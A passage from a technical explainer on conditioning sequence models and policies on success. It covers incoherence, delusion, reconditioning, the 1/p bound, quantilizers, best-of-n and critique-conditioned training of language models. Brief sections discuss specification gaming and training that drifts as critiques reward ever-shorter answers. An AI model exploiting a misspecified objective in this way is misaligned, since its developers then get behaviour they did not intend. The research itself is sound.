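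Douglas and colleagues connect this to delusion by treating the player's skill as the hidden fact. Suppose a dataset contains a few experts and many weak players, and both groups often open with the same daring move. Most players who make the move are weak, so the model predicts a bad result and avoids it. This makes the model too cautious about plans that only a skilled player can finish. The problem is smaller when a user can request an expert's play, because the request specifies who will make the remaining moves.

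### Incoherence as a KL divergence

Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence by comparing a policy π with a second policy based on π's own chances of success:

π^δ(*a* | *s*) ∝ P_π(success | *s*, *a*)^(1/δ)

Here P_π is the probability of success if the agent takes action *a* and then follows π. The temperature δ sets how strongly the second policy favors actions with better chances. Incoherence is the KL divergence of π from this second policy, added up over the steps of an episode:

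incoherence = E_π[Σ log(π(*a* | *s*) / π^δ(*a* | *s*))]

The conditioned runner has a success rate of 1 on the ridge and 0.75 in the forest. At a temperature of 1, the second policy takes the ridge with probability 1 / (1 + 0.75), or 57%. The conditioned runner takes it 40% of the time, which gives an incoherence of 0.059, and the choices at the second fork add nothing to this figure.

A policy is coherent if its incoherence is zero, but coherence is different from being the best policy. The three runners in this table all avoid the chasm:

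| | Takes the ridge | Wins the prize | Incoherence at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned | 40% | 85% | 0.059 |
| Coherent | 57% | 89% | 0 |
| Best | 100% | 100% | 0.56 |

The best policy has the highest incoherence because it favors the ridge far more strongly than a coherent policy would at a temperature of 1. As the temperature falls towards zero, the coherent policy approaches the best one.

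Incoherence can also be harmless. If the forest trail always led to the prize, the conditioned runner would take the ridge only a third of the time, with an incoherence of 0.057, but would win every race. Exact conditioning always succeeds when the agent's actions alone decide the outcome, as when a text only has to pass a fixed check. Incoherence does harm when chance affects the result, as on the original forest trail, or when some successes are worth more than others.

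### Does retraining on its own actions help?

If the conditioned runner's races become the new training data, every ridge runner in that data wins. Conditioning on winning again then gives the ridge a probability of 0.4 / 0.85, or 47%. Karwowski and Douglas prove that reconditioning never lowers the chance of success, and it converges to an optimal policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability. Retraining on the model's own actions also removes delusion, since the new data includes the outcomes of uninformed choices.

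Douglas and colleagues tested both effects with small transformers. For delusion, they used a padlock game in which a player flips one of 15 switches per turn until the settings match a secret code. The code's first ten digits were always the same and the last five were random. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code, so a model could learn the first ten digits but could only guess the rest.

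In the training data, the lock opened once the experts had set the last switches, so the model predicted that it would also open after its own guesses. The researchers measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities that the lock would open and the correct ones. They then retrained the model on its own games, labeling each game a failure if the model didn't find the code.

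| | Delusion | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not measured | 0.05% |

For scale, being certain of something that happens only a quarter of the time gives a divergence of 1.386. Retraining made the model's predictions about the lock much more accurate but barely improved its play. Nothing in its own games could reveal the next code, so it could improve only by trying more combinations. The model trained on random play had as many training steps as the other two stages combined, so comparing the results suggests how much the expert games contributed.

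The failure labels were essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a language model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. That text contains the model's guesses but no response from the world, whereas the padlock records included what the lock did.

To study incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play first against a random opponent, and retrained it on 10,000 of those games. They did this twice and averaged the results over four repetitions. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5.

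| | Score without conditioning | Score conditioned on winning | Measured incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.57 | 0.71 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.73 | 0.82 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.77 | 0.83 | 4.63 |

The conditioned model's score rose, but its incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. Douglas and colleagues had predicted that incoherence would fall only in the limit of many rounds. They also used an earlier definition of incoherence, the KL divergence between the model's behavior with and without conditioning, which measures how much conditioning still changes the model's play.

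These results are good evidence that retraining helps, but only weak evidence that it helps by reducing incoherence. Reconditioning also improves policies in problems with a single choice, where there are no later actions to misjudge. For example, it raised the commuters' punctuality from 71.8% to 77.3%. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to show that the model's early moves improved because its later ones had.

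Karwowski and Douglas later found a similar pattern with the newer definition. At a fixed temperature, incoherence fell during the first rounds of reconditioning and then rose again, as the policies became more decisive than they should be at that temperature. Over the first four rounds in 140 small problems, lower incoherence went with higher returns, with an average correlation of 0.98. They suggest using incoherence to monitor training. But both quantities tend to change steadily from round to round, so a high correlation is weak evidence that either causes the other.

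### The link to the effective horizon

Incoherence might also help explain why some tasks are hard for reinforcement learning in general. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated the exact value of every action in 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games and grid puzzles. In about two thirds of them, an agent could play optimally by always taking the action that would be best if all later moves were random.

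PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it. The mountain race lacks the property because the forest looks better if later moves are random. Looking two steps ahead is enough to find the safe branch of the ridge.

The effective horizon generalizes this idea. Suppose a planner tries every sequence of *k* actions and estimates the value of each one from *m* random continuations. With A actions available at each step, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

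*k* + log_A(*m*)

that finds an optimal policy at least half the time. In the worst case, learning by random exploration takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the number can instead grow exponentially with the effective horizon, which was much shorter in most of their environments. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the measure to environments with chance.

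Karwowski and Douglas noticed that the helpful property in these environments is the absence of the conflict that causes incoherence. The best action if later moves follow the prior is also the best action if they follow a good policy. They tested the connection on 140 randomly generated problems with 4 to 122 states, using a policy obtained by conditioning random play on success. They compared its incoherence with two measures of difficulty:

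| Measure of difficulty | Correlation with incoherence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often the best action under random play differs from the truly best action | 0.395 | 0.245 to 0.526 |
| Estimated effective horizon | 0.244 | 0.082 to 0.394 |

Both correlations are positive but modest, corresponding to about 16% and 6% of the variation in incoherence. The first is meaningful only at temperatures near 1, and Karwowski and Douglas can't fully explain why.

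Deep reinforcement learning may behave roughly like conditioning a prior on success, but the evidence for this is indirect. PPO keeps learning from its latest behavior, so it should resemble repeated reconditioning more than conditioning once. The 140 problems were also far smaller than an Atari game. The results support the narrower claim that incoherence tends to be higher in problems where the value of an action under random play is a poor guide.

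### What about large language models?

Neither Douglas and colleagues nor Karwowski and Douglas tested a large language model, but there are reasons to expect both errors in one. Writers often know things that their text doesn't state, and a language model's output becomes part of the text it continues. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model guessing that a paper's author is called Maxwell. The guess then appears in the context as if written by someone who had read the paper, so the model may repeat it with more confidence. In a conversation imagined by Ortega and colleagues, a fast-food assistant keeps returning to its claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even though the customer keeps correcting it.

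Ortega and colleagues expect little delusion if the user's words contain most of what the model needs to know, and more if they are ambiguous. A model can also invent facts for other reasons, such as gaps in its training data, and these examples don't show what share of invented facts comes from delusion.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with large models. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. An answer counted as correct if the model added the latest number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models still made more mistakes at turn 100 when more errors had been planted. Larger models had the same problem, but thinking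 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not.

This shows that a model's apparent past behavior can change its later behavior, but it doesn't test either error directly. No necessary information about the numbers was hidden from the models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text continue a record full of errors with more errors. This resembles Douglas and colleagues' idea that earlier actions are evidence about who is acting. But the experiment didn't condition on success or check whether models avoid plans they could complete.

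The result for thinking models fits the theory that training a model on its own outputs helps, since developers commonly train thinking models by reinforcement learning. It also fits the simpler explanation that writing out the sum makes the earlier answers matter less. Douglas and colleagues call for experiments on how training with human feedback changes incoherence, and raise the possibility of deliberately keeping both errors as a safety measure.

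To study incoherence, Karwowski and Douglas propose starting with sequence models trained on a controlled set of games such as chess. Researchers could then calculate how good each move is if the players in the data finish the game, and how good it is if the model finishes it instead. This would be much harder with a language model, because it has too many possible continuations to list and many of its tasks have no exact test of success.

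## How strongly does conditioning on success optimize?

Conditioning on success can change a policy a little or a lot. It raised the commuters' share of cycling only from 40% to 54.5%. But a language model that conditioned perfectly on passing a fixed check would pass every time, even if only one in a thousand of its original answers passed. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which also limits how much one round of conditioning can change a policy.

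### The 1/p bound

Let *p* be the probability of success under the prior policy. Bayes' rule applies to a whole trajectory τ just as it does to an action:

P(τ | success) = P(τ) × P(success | τ) / *p* ≤ P(τ) / *p*

The inequality holds because P(success | τ) can't exceed 1, so conditioning on success can make a trajectory at most 1/*p* times as probable. If 1% of trajectories succeed, a trajectory whose probability was one in a million rises to at most one in 10,000. For the commuters, *p* is 66%, so the cap is 1.52, and cycling became 1.36 times as common.

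The same cap limits harm. Suppose the prior policy causes an average of $1 of damage per episode, and 1% of its episodes succeed. Conditioning on success can then raise the average damage to at most $100. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which trajectories are harmful, but a hundredfold increase is tolerable only if the prior policy was very safe.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around this kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the agent, called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by their expected score on the designer's objective, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. This amounts to conditioning on an event with probability *q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.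 On average, an agent that picks from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times as much harm as one that copies the trusted distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times as much.

No other strategy with the same cap scores higher. If no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely, the best an agent can do is raise the highest-scoring actions to that limit and drop the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for objectives that leave out some costs:

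average true performance ≥ average score − *k*/*q*

Here *k* limits the average unstated harm of the demonstrators' own behavior. If *k* is 1 point, imitating everyone loses at most 1 point to unstated harm, while imitating the top 10% could lose 10. Imitating the top 10% therefore has the better guarantee only if it raises the average score by more than 9 points. The guarantee fails if the objective can also leave out unlimited benefits, because large benefits could then offset large harms in the demonstrators' average.

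Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations on three tasks with misleading objectives. These quantilizers beat reinforcement learning agents that maximized the objective on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping-robot task, using the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, so these tests don't show that the guarantee predicts where the method will work.

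### When the bound doesn't hold

The 1/*p* bound applies to conditioning whole trajectories on success, including the chance events in them. An agent that conditions again at every step can exceed the bound.

Suppose half of all patients recover without help, and the other half develop a severe illness that only one drug cures. Doctors in the data gave that drug to 1% of the severe cases. Overall, 50.5% of patients recovered, so the cap is 1.98. But a model that is conditioned on recovery only after the illness has become severe will always prescribe the drug. The sequence "severe illness, then drug" rises from 0.5% of cases to 50%, a hundredfold increase. Conditioning whole trajectories on recovery would raise it only to about 1%, because most recoveries happen without the drug. The larger increase saves lives here, but any side effect of the drug would also become 100 times as common.

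The cap still holds from each state onward. Only 1% of severe cases recovered, so the cap for them is 100. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, conditioning at every step produces the same trajectories as conditioning once, so the original cap holds. Text generation fits this description if *p* is the success rate on the particular prompt. The cap is therefore loosest on the prompts where the model succeeds least often.

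MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% in each of six independent decisions, a particular combination of choices can become up to a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Real models also only approximate conditioning. Russo proves that in a deterministic environment, a model's success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the ideal, where Δ is its extra prediction loss over a whole successful trajectory. If Δ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. But the cap on individual trajectories need not hold, because a model with that loss could put almost 2% of its probability on behavior that never occurs in the data.

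### What does success conditioning maximize?

The 1/*p* bound limits the effect of conditioning but doesn't say how large the effect will be. Russo shows that it depends on how much the choice of action affects the chance of success, and measures this with a quantity called action-influence:

action-influence = variance of the success rate across actions / (average success rate)²

The variance weights each action by how often the prior policy takes it. Action-influence is zero if the policy always takes the same action or if every action works equally well.

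Policy change is the chi-squared divergence of the conditioned policy π₊ from the prior policy π₀:

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(*a* | *s*) × (π₊(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*) − 1)²

Russo proves that action-influence, policy change and relative improvement are equal in every state. Relative improvement is the rise in the success rate from using π₊ for one choice and π₀ afterwards, divided by the original success rate.

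In Russo's two-action example, where the success rates are 49.5% and 50.5%, conditioning changes an even split between the actions to 49.5% and 50.5%. For the commuters, the bus's success rate is 16 percentage points below average and the bicycle's is 24 points above. The variance of the success rate is 0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.0384, and dividing by 0.66² gives 0.088.

| | Two-action example | Commuters |
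|---|---|---|
| Success rate before | 50% | 66% |
| Success rate after | 50.005% | 71.8% |
| Relative improvement | 0.01% | 8.8% |
| Policy change | 0.01% | 8.8% |
| Action-influence | 0.01% | 8.8% |

The proof takes a few lines. Write V for the average success rate in a state and A for an action's advantage, its success rate minus V. Bayes' rule then becomes

π₊ / π₀ − 1 = A / V

Averaging the square of the left side under the prior policy π₀ gives the policy change, and averaging the square of the right side gives the action-influence, so the two are equal. Dividing the average advantage under π₊ by V gives the same number, because π₊ multiplies each action's prior probability by 1 + A/V and the advantages average to zero under π₀.

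Russo's main theorem says that the success-conditioned policy is the exact solution to an optimization problem:

maximize L(π), subject to Σ *d*⁺(*s*) × χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σ *d*⁺(*s*) × I(*s*)

L(π) is the first-order improvement, an estimate of the rise in success rate that assumes the agent visits each state as often as before. I(*s*) is the action-influence, and *d*⁺(*s*) is the average number of visits to state *s* in successful trajectories. Bayes' rule makes each action's relative change in probability proportional to its relative advantage, which maximizes L for a fixed amount of policy change.

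Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO also try to improve a policy while keeping it close to the old one. Their users choose how far the policy may move, whereas in success conditioning the data determines this. In every state, the actual relative improvement is at least the action-influence, so exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. Russo concludes that when it fails, it hardly changes the policy, and that developers can detect this before using the new policy by comparing its action probabilities with the old policy's along recorded successful trajectories.

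Russo's description of the method as conservative fits individual choices better than long plans. Suppose a random player enters ten binary digits and only one code opens a lock. At each digit, if the player has made no mistake so far, one choice keeps success possible and the other rules it out, which gives an action-influence of 1. The first-order improvement over ten digits is therefore 10 times the original success rate. But perfect conditioning picks the right digit every time, so success rises from one in 1,024 to certainty, an improvement of 1,023 times the original rate. The first-order figure is much lower because it adds up the benefits of changing each digit while the others stay random.

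Treating the whole code as one action gives the right answer immediately. When the action fully determines success, its influence is 1/*p* − 1, or 1,023 here. Conditioning therefore optimizes weakly when outcomes depend mostly on luck, but very strongly when success is rare and depends entirely on the agent's choices.

### Why rare actions gain little

Because of the 1/*p* cap, a rare action stays rare unless success is also rare. If one commuter in 1,000 takes a taxi and taxis are always on time, conditioning raises the taxi's share from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

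Limiting a new policy's chi-squared divergence from the prior restricts increases in rare actions much more than limiting its KL divergence from the prior. Suppose the limit is 1 and an action has a prior probability of one in a million. The chi-squared limit allows that probability to rise to about 0.1%, while the KL limit allows about 9.5%. Russo proves that for a small prior probability δ, the maximum is proportional to √δ under the chi-squared limit and to 1/log(1/δ) under the KL limit. The chi-squared limit restricts dropping actions less than it restricts raising rare ones, so a policy can still concentrate on one action that was already common.

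### Return thresholds as proxy rewards

Russo's guarantees require a yes-or-no outcome. To apply them to returns between 0 and 1, one can label each episode a success with probability equal to its return. An episode with a return of 0.7 then counts as a success 70% of the time. The success rate equals the average return, so any gain in the success rate is an equal gain in average return.

In practice, people usually count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo treats this as a proxy reward and calculates its effect on the true one:

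first-order improvement with proxy / first-order improvement with faithful labels = √(proxy's action-influence / true action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the proxy and their true advantages. A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply without changing their ranking too much.

Russo illustrates this with 100 actions that the prior policy takes equally often. Ninety-nine of them return 0.5 on average, with most results near 0 or 1. One special action returns 0.9 on average and varies little. The table below simplifies the example by giving the 99 ordinary actions the same beta distribution, with both parameters equal to 0.5. The average return before conditioning is 0.504.

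| What counts as success | Special action succeeds | Ordinary action succeeds | Special action's new share | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance equal to the return | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the improvement, because the special action nearly always reaches it and the others usually don't. At 0.99, the policy gets worse, because only extreme luck produces such a high return and the more variable actions get that lucky more often. Someone who raises the threshold to optimize harder may therefore see the policy improve at first and then decline.

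### KL-regularized reinforcement learning as inference

Developers who fine-tune language models often weight answers by the exponential of a reward instead of keeping only successes. They train a policy π to maximize

E[*r*] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *r* is the reward for an answer, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy for this objective is a Bayesian posterior:

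π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π\*.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is the main reason this training works so well. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer (or answers, if several tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the model keeps much of its original variety and fluency. They also note that some methods get comparable results by minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning. But their account doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

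This training can optimize strongly even though it can be described as inference. If the largest possible reward is zero, exp(*r*/β) is the probability of the optimality event, and Z is the *p* in the 1/*p* bound. Lowering β makes the event rarer, which raises the bound.

If the reward is each option's on-time rate, the commuters would cycle 49.9% of the time at β = 1 and 97.3% of the time at β = 0.1. Conditioning on arriving on time corresponds to a β of about 0.68, a value determined by the success rates rather than chosen by anyone.

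### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from a model, scores them and returns the best one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its original probability. Best-of-*n* can therefore raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of *n*, the same limit as conditioning on an event with probability 1/*n*.

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Many papers state that its KL divergence from the original model equals log(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally probable answers, one right and one wrong. However large *n* is, the right answer's probability can at most double, so the KL divergence never exceeds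 log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.62 for *n* = 100 and keeps growing as *n* increases. It is accurate when the model has so many possible answers that it is unlikely to draw the same one twice.

In that case, best-of-*n* stays closer to the original model than choosing at random from the top 1/*n* of answers, as a quantilizer does:

| *n* | KL, best-of-*n* | KL, top 1/*n* | Best-of-*n* beats an original answer | Top 1/*n* beats an original answer |
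|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Best-of-*n* has a smaller KL divergence and a lower win rate than choosing from the top 1/*n* because it sometimes returns an answer from below that cutoff. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other divergences. Its results imply that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-*n* is at most *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1, or about 49 for *n* = 100, compared with 99 for choosing from the top 1%.

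If an answer can only pass or fail, and each draw passes with probability *p*, best-of-*n* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that passes 1% of the time would pass 63% of the time with 100 draws. Drawing until an answer passes would reproduce exact conditioning and take 1/*p* draws on average. Training a model on its successes moves these extra draws to training, instead of repeating them each time someone uses the model.

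### What happens over many rounds?

Reconditioning trains a new model on the conditioned model's behavior, then conditions again. In a deterministic environment, each round multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(total reward) and rescales. After *k* rounds,

P_*k*(τ) ∝ P(τ) × exp(*k* × total reward of τ)

This is the same as conditioning once with every reward multiplied by *k*. Karwowski and Douglas state the result for when the number of rounds is a power of two, but the calculation works for any *k*. After ten rounds, the courier from the earlier example would therefore go left 99.99% of the time, the same as after one round at a temperature of 0.1. As *k* grows, almost all the probability goes to the trajectories with the highest reward, which explains the convergence to an optimal policy described earlier.

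The equivalence fails when chance affects the result. In the earlier example, A yields 0 or −10 with equal probability, and B always yields −2. One round of exact conditioning chooses A 79% of the time. Two rounds raise this to 93%, while one round with doubled rewards raises it to 96%. Further rounds make the choice of A increasingly certain, because A is more likely than B to produce the optimality event, even though its average reward is worse.

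A better definition of success reverses the outcome. If −10 is rescaled to 0 and 0 is rescaled to 1, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.8. With these averages as success rates, each round multiplies the odds of B by 1.6. Brun and Sun study an update that works this way, and their convergence proof also covers stochastic environments.

Brun and Sun also calculate that, for a single choice, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate grows no faster than log(1/ε). By their formula, nine rounds are enough to bring the commuters within one percentage point of the best possible rate, 90%, though they actually need only seven. Progress is much slower when the options differ only slightly. The policy in Russo's two-action example needs 230 rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time.

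For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, the guaranteed number of rounds grows like 1/ε^*m*, where *m* depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Standard planning methods need only about log(1/ε) rounds, but they assume a known environment. Brun and Sun see the slowness as partly an advantage because it avoids sudden changes and keeps every original action available. Their rates are worst-case limits, so typical tasks may need fewer rounds.

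### Reinforcement learning as many small rounds

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, turns out to be reconditioning with very short rounds. Ordinary success conditioning trains a model for many steps on each batch of successes. Russo proves that the first of these training steps points in exactly the direction that raises the success rate fastest:

−∇(imitation loss) = ∇(success rate) / success rate

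The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which describes how a quantity changes as the network's parameters change. REINFORCE takes one step along this gradient, collects new trajectories from the updated policy and repeats. If the developer instead keeps training on the old successes, later steps move the model towards the success-conditioned version of the old policy, which generally isn't the direction of fastest improvement for the updated policy.

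Success conditioning and this kind of reinforcement learning therefore differ in how often they replace the prior policy. One full round stops at a fixed target, but thousands of small steps can move the policy far beyond it. Longer rounds make better use of each batch of trajectories, which matters because generating and checking them often takes more resources than extra training steps.

### How the cap grows

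The 1/*p* bound applies to each round separately, so the caps multiply. If *p*₀ is the original success rate, *p*₁ the rate after one round, and so on, then *k* rounds can make a trajectory at most

1 / (*p*₀ × *p*₁ × … × *p*_(*k*−1))

times as probable as it was originally. For the commuters, this gives:

| Rounds | Share who cycle | Arrive on time | Cap compared with the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
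| 0 | 40.0% | 66.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 71.8% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 68.4% | 77.3% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 79.5% | 81.8% | 2.73 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 85.0% | 3.33 |
| 5 | 92.6% | 87.1% | 3.92 |

The cap has little effect on cycling, which was already common, but a large effect on rare behavior. If one commuter in 1,000 originally took a taxi, and taxis are always on time, the taxi's share is only 0.4% after five rounds, but 33% after 50 and 99% after 100. Each round's policy stays close to the previous one, but the final policy is far from what the original commuters did.

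How fast the cap grows depends on what counts as success. If a text only has to pass a fixed check, the success rate is 100% after one round of perfect conditioning, and the cap stays at 1/*p*₀ however many rounds follow. If developers keep the top 10% of answers in each round, the standard rises as the model improves. The cap is 10 after one round and 100,000 after five. Upside-down reinforcement learning similarly raises its standard by conditioning on higher returns after each batch of episodes.

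With limited data, rare behavior may disappear before it becomes common. A training set of 10,000 trajectories will probably contain no example of something that happens once in a million. Russo suggests adding exploration when collecting data. This would help the policy find better actions but weaken the assurance that the final policy uses only behavior from the original data.

A KL penalty can keep repeated training close to the original model if developers always measure the divergence from that model. The best policy is then π₀ × exp(*r*/β) / Z, however long training continues. If developers instead replace the reference model with the latest version after each full round, the best policy after *k* rounds is proportional to π₀ × exp(*k* × *r*/β), and the penalty limits only the size of each step.

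## How are language models conditioned on outcomes?

Developers can condition a language model through its prompt, through labels it learned in training, through the choice of training examples, or through how they sample from it. Ideally, each method would multiply a text's original probability by its chance of success. The methods differ in who judges success and in how close the model comes to this ideal.

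### Prompts that imply a good result

The easiest method is to give the model the beginning of a document that would probably continue well. Anthropic gives an example from 2021 in which researchers placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that another helpful answer became the most probable continuation.

A prompt conditions on the presence of certain text, which is looser than conditioning on a measured outcome. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor that reads "a correct proof follows" writes each proof with probability

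P(proof | phrase) ∝ P(proof) × P(phrase | proof)

The last factor is how often writers put the phrase before that proof, and they also put it before wrong proofs. Suppose 20% of the proofs in the training data are correct, and writers use the phrase for half of the correct ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. Then only a third of the proofs that follow the phrase are correct, and the predictor will produce correct proofs at the same rate. Conditioning on the proof passing a reliable check would give a correct proof every time.

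Hubinger and colleagues call a prompt a direct conditional because it specifies the exact text the model observes. An indirect conditional specifies only a criterion that the text must meet. They also found that prompts can fail. When they tried to get a serious attempt at solving AI alignment from davinci, a base version of GPT-3, presenting the document as a technical report from an alignment research group did not seem to help. They got such an attempt more easily from the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

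### Labels with a measured meaning

Developers can tie a phrase to a real measurement by scoring the training texts and labeling each one with its score. Korbak, Shi and colleagues did this during pre-training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They used a classifier to rate each sentence for toxicity, then put one of two control tokens before it, meaning "good" or "bad". A control token is an artificial word that developers add to the model's vocabulary. To get inoffensive text, the user starts the prompt with the "good" token.

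The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with control tokens. The same classifier labeled the training data and scored the generated text, so these scores measure how well the model follows the labels, not how offensive the text would seem to people.

Korbak and colleagues compared control tokens with four other methods, including discarding the worst documents. They also tested the methods on avoiding personal information and on following a style guide for Python code. Closeness to GPT-3 served as a rough measure of general ability. Only control tokens gave one of the best trade-offs between task score and closeness to GPT-3 on all three tasks. Discarding documents scored better than control tokens only on the Python task. A model trained with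 control tokens can learn language and facts from bad text without imitating it, much as the decision transformer learned from poorly played Atari games.

*Quark* had already combined labels with repeated rounds. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used this loop:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a scorer rates each continuation.
2. The program sorts all the continuations collected so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own reward token.
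3. The model trains to predict each continuation given its token, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. In the next round, the program asks for continuations from the top group.

Quark's groups are relative, so the standard for the "top fifth" rises as the collection improves. Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 GPT-2 continuations was toxic from 52.0% to 3.5%, while PPO reduced it to 4.4%. People who compared the two methods' outputs rated each less toxic in 12% of pairs, but they more often found Quark's text more fluent.

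Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a bad answer and a good answer to the same question into one training sequence, each after a word such as "Bad" or "Good". The model could learn from this what made one answer better than the other. Because the two answers were often similar, it could also have learned to copy. To discourage this, they hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. After training, the user needs to supply only the word "Good" to request a good answer.

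They compared this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. Human judges preferred their method's summaries 45.3% of the time and RLHF's 30.8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The judges also preferred their method to a version with ordinary labels and no paired answers, by 42.3% to 29.6%. The tests used language models from 2021 and 2022 and the researchers' own RLHF baseline, so they don't show how the method would compare with current training.

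A label can also be a number. The forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* presents software that gives a language model an exact target score. Users can then ask for a higher score than any in the training data, but Nguyen and colleagues' results for simulated robots suggest that such requests can fail badly.

### Whole critiques as conditions

Later work replaced one-word labels with full critiques. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model with about seven billion parameters answer math problems. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each answer. The researchers then trained the first model to predict the answer from the question and the critique. With perfect training, the probability the model gives each answer is proportional to the answer's original probability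 times the chance that the answer would receive that critique.

To get a good answer, the user writes a glowing critique before the model answers. In a second stage, the model answers new questions conditioned on such a critique. GPT-5-nano then critiques the actual answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with this new critique. A bad answer therefore enters the data with a bad critique. Upside-down reinforcement learning similarly relabels each episode with the return the agent actually obtained.

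The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of math problems. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.0% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Conditioning on critiques, one stage | 28.8% |
| Conditioning on critiques, then repeated rounds | 38.7% |
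| GRPO | 38.4% |

One stage of conditioning added 1.8 points, and the repeated rounds added 9.9. The final model scored higher than the GRPO model on some of the five tests and lower on others, so the result is best read as a tie. Training the base model in reverse, to write the critique given the answer, lowered its accuracy to 9.1%.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the model responds to the critique. They gave the same critiques to an ordinary instruction-tuned model as part of its prompt. The table shows accuracy on one of the five tests, where the base model scored 63.8%.

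| Critique supplied in advance | Model trained on critiques | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| Entirely negative | 17.1% | 77.4% |

The instruction-tuned model gave equally good answers whichever critique it received. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its training, which used only verified good answers. The model trained on critiques learned what they mean, but it gained less than five points over the base model when conditioned on a correct answer. Perfect conditioning would score 100%. The model had far less trouble producing bad answers, which takes no mathematical skill.

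The repeated rounds of training were unstable because critiques praised short answers for being concise, and further training then made the answers even shorter. Luo and colleagues removed all conditions that mentioned length, and the answers then grew steadily longer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models trained to use critiques may follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

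### Training only on what passed

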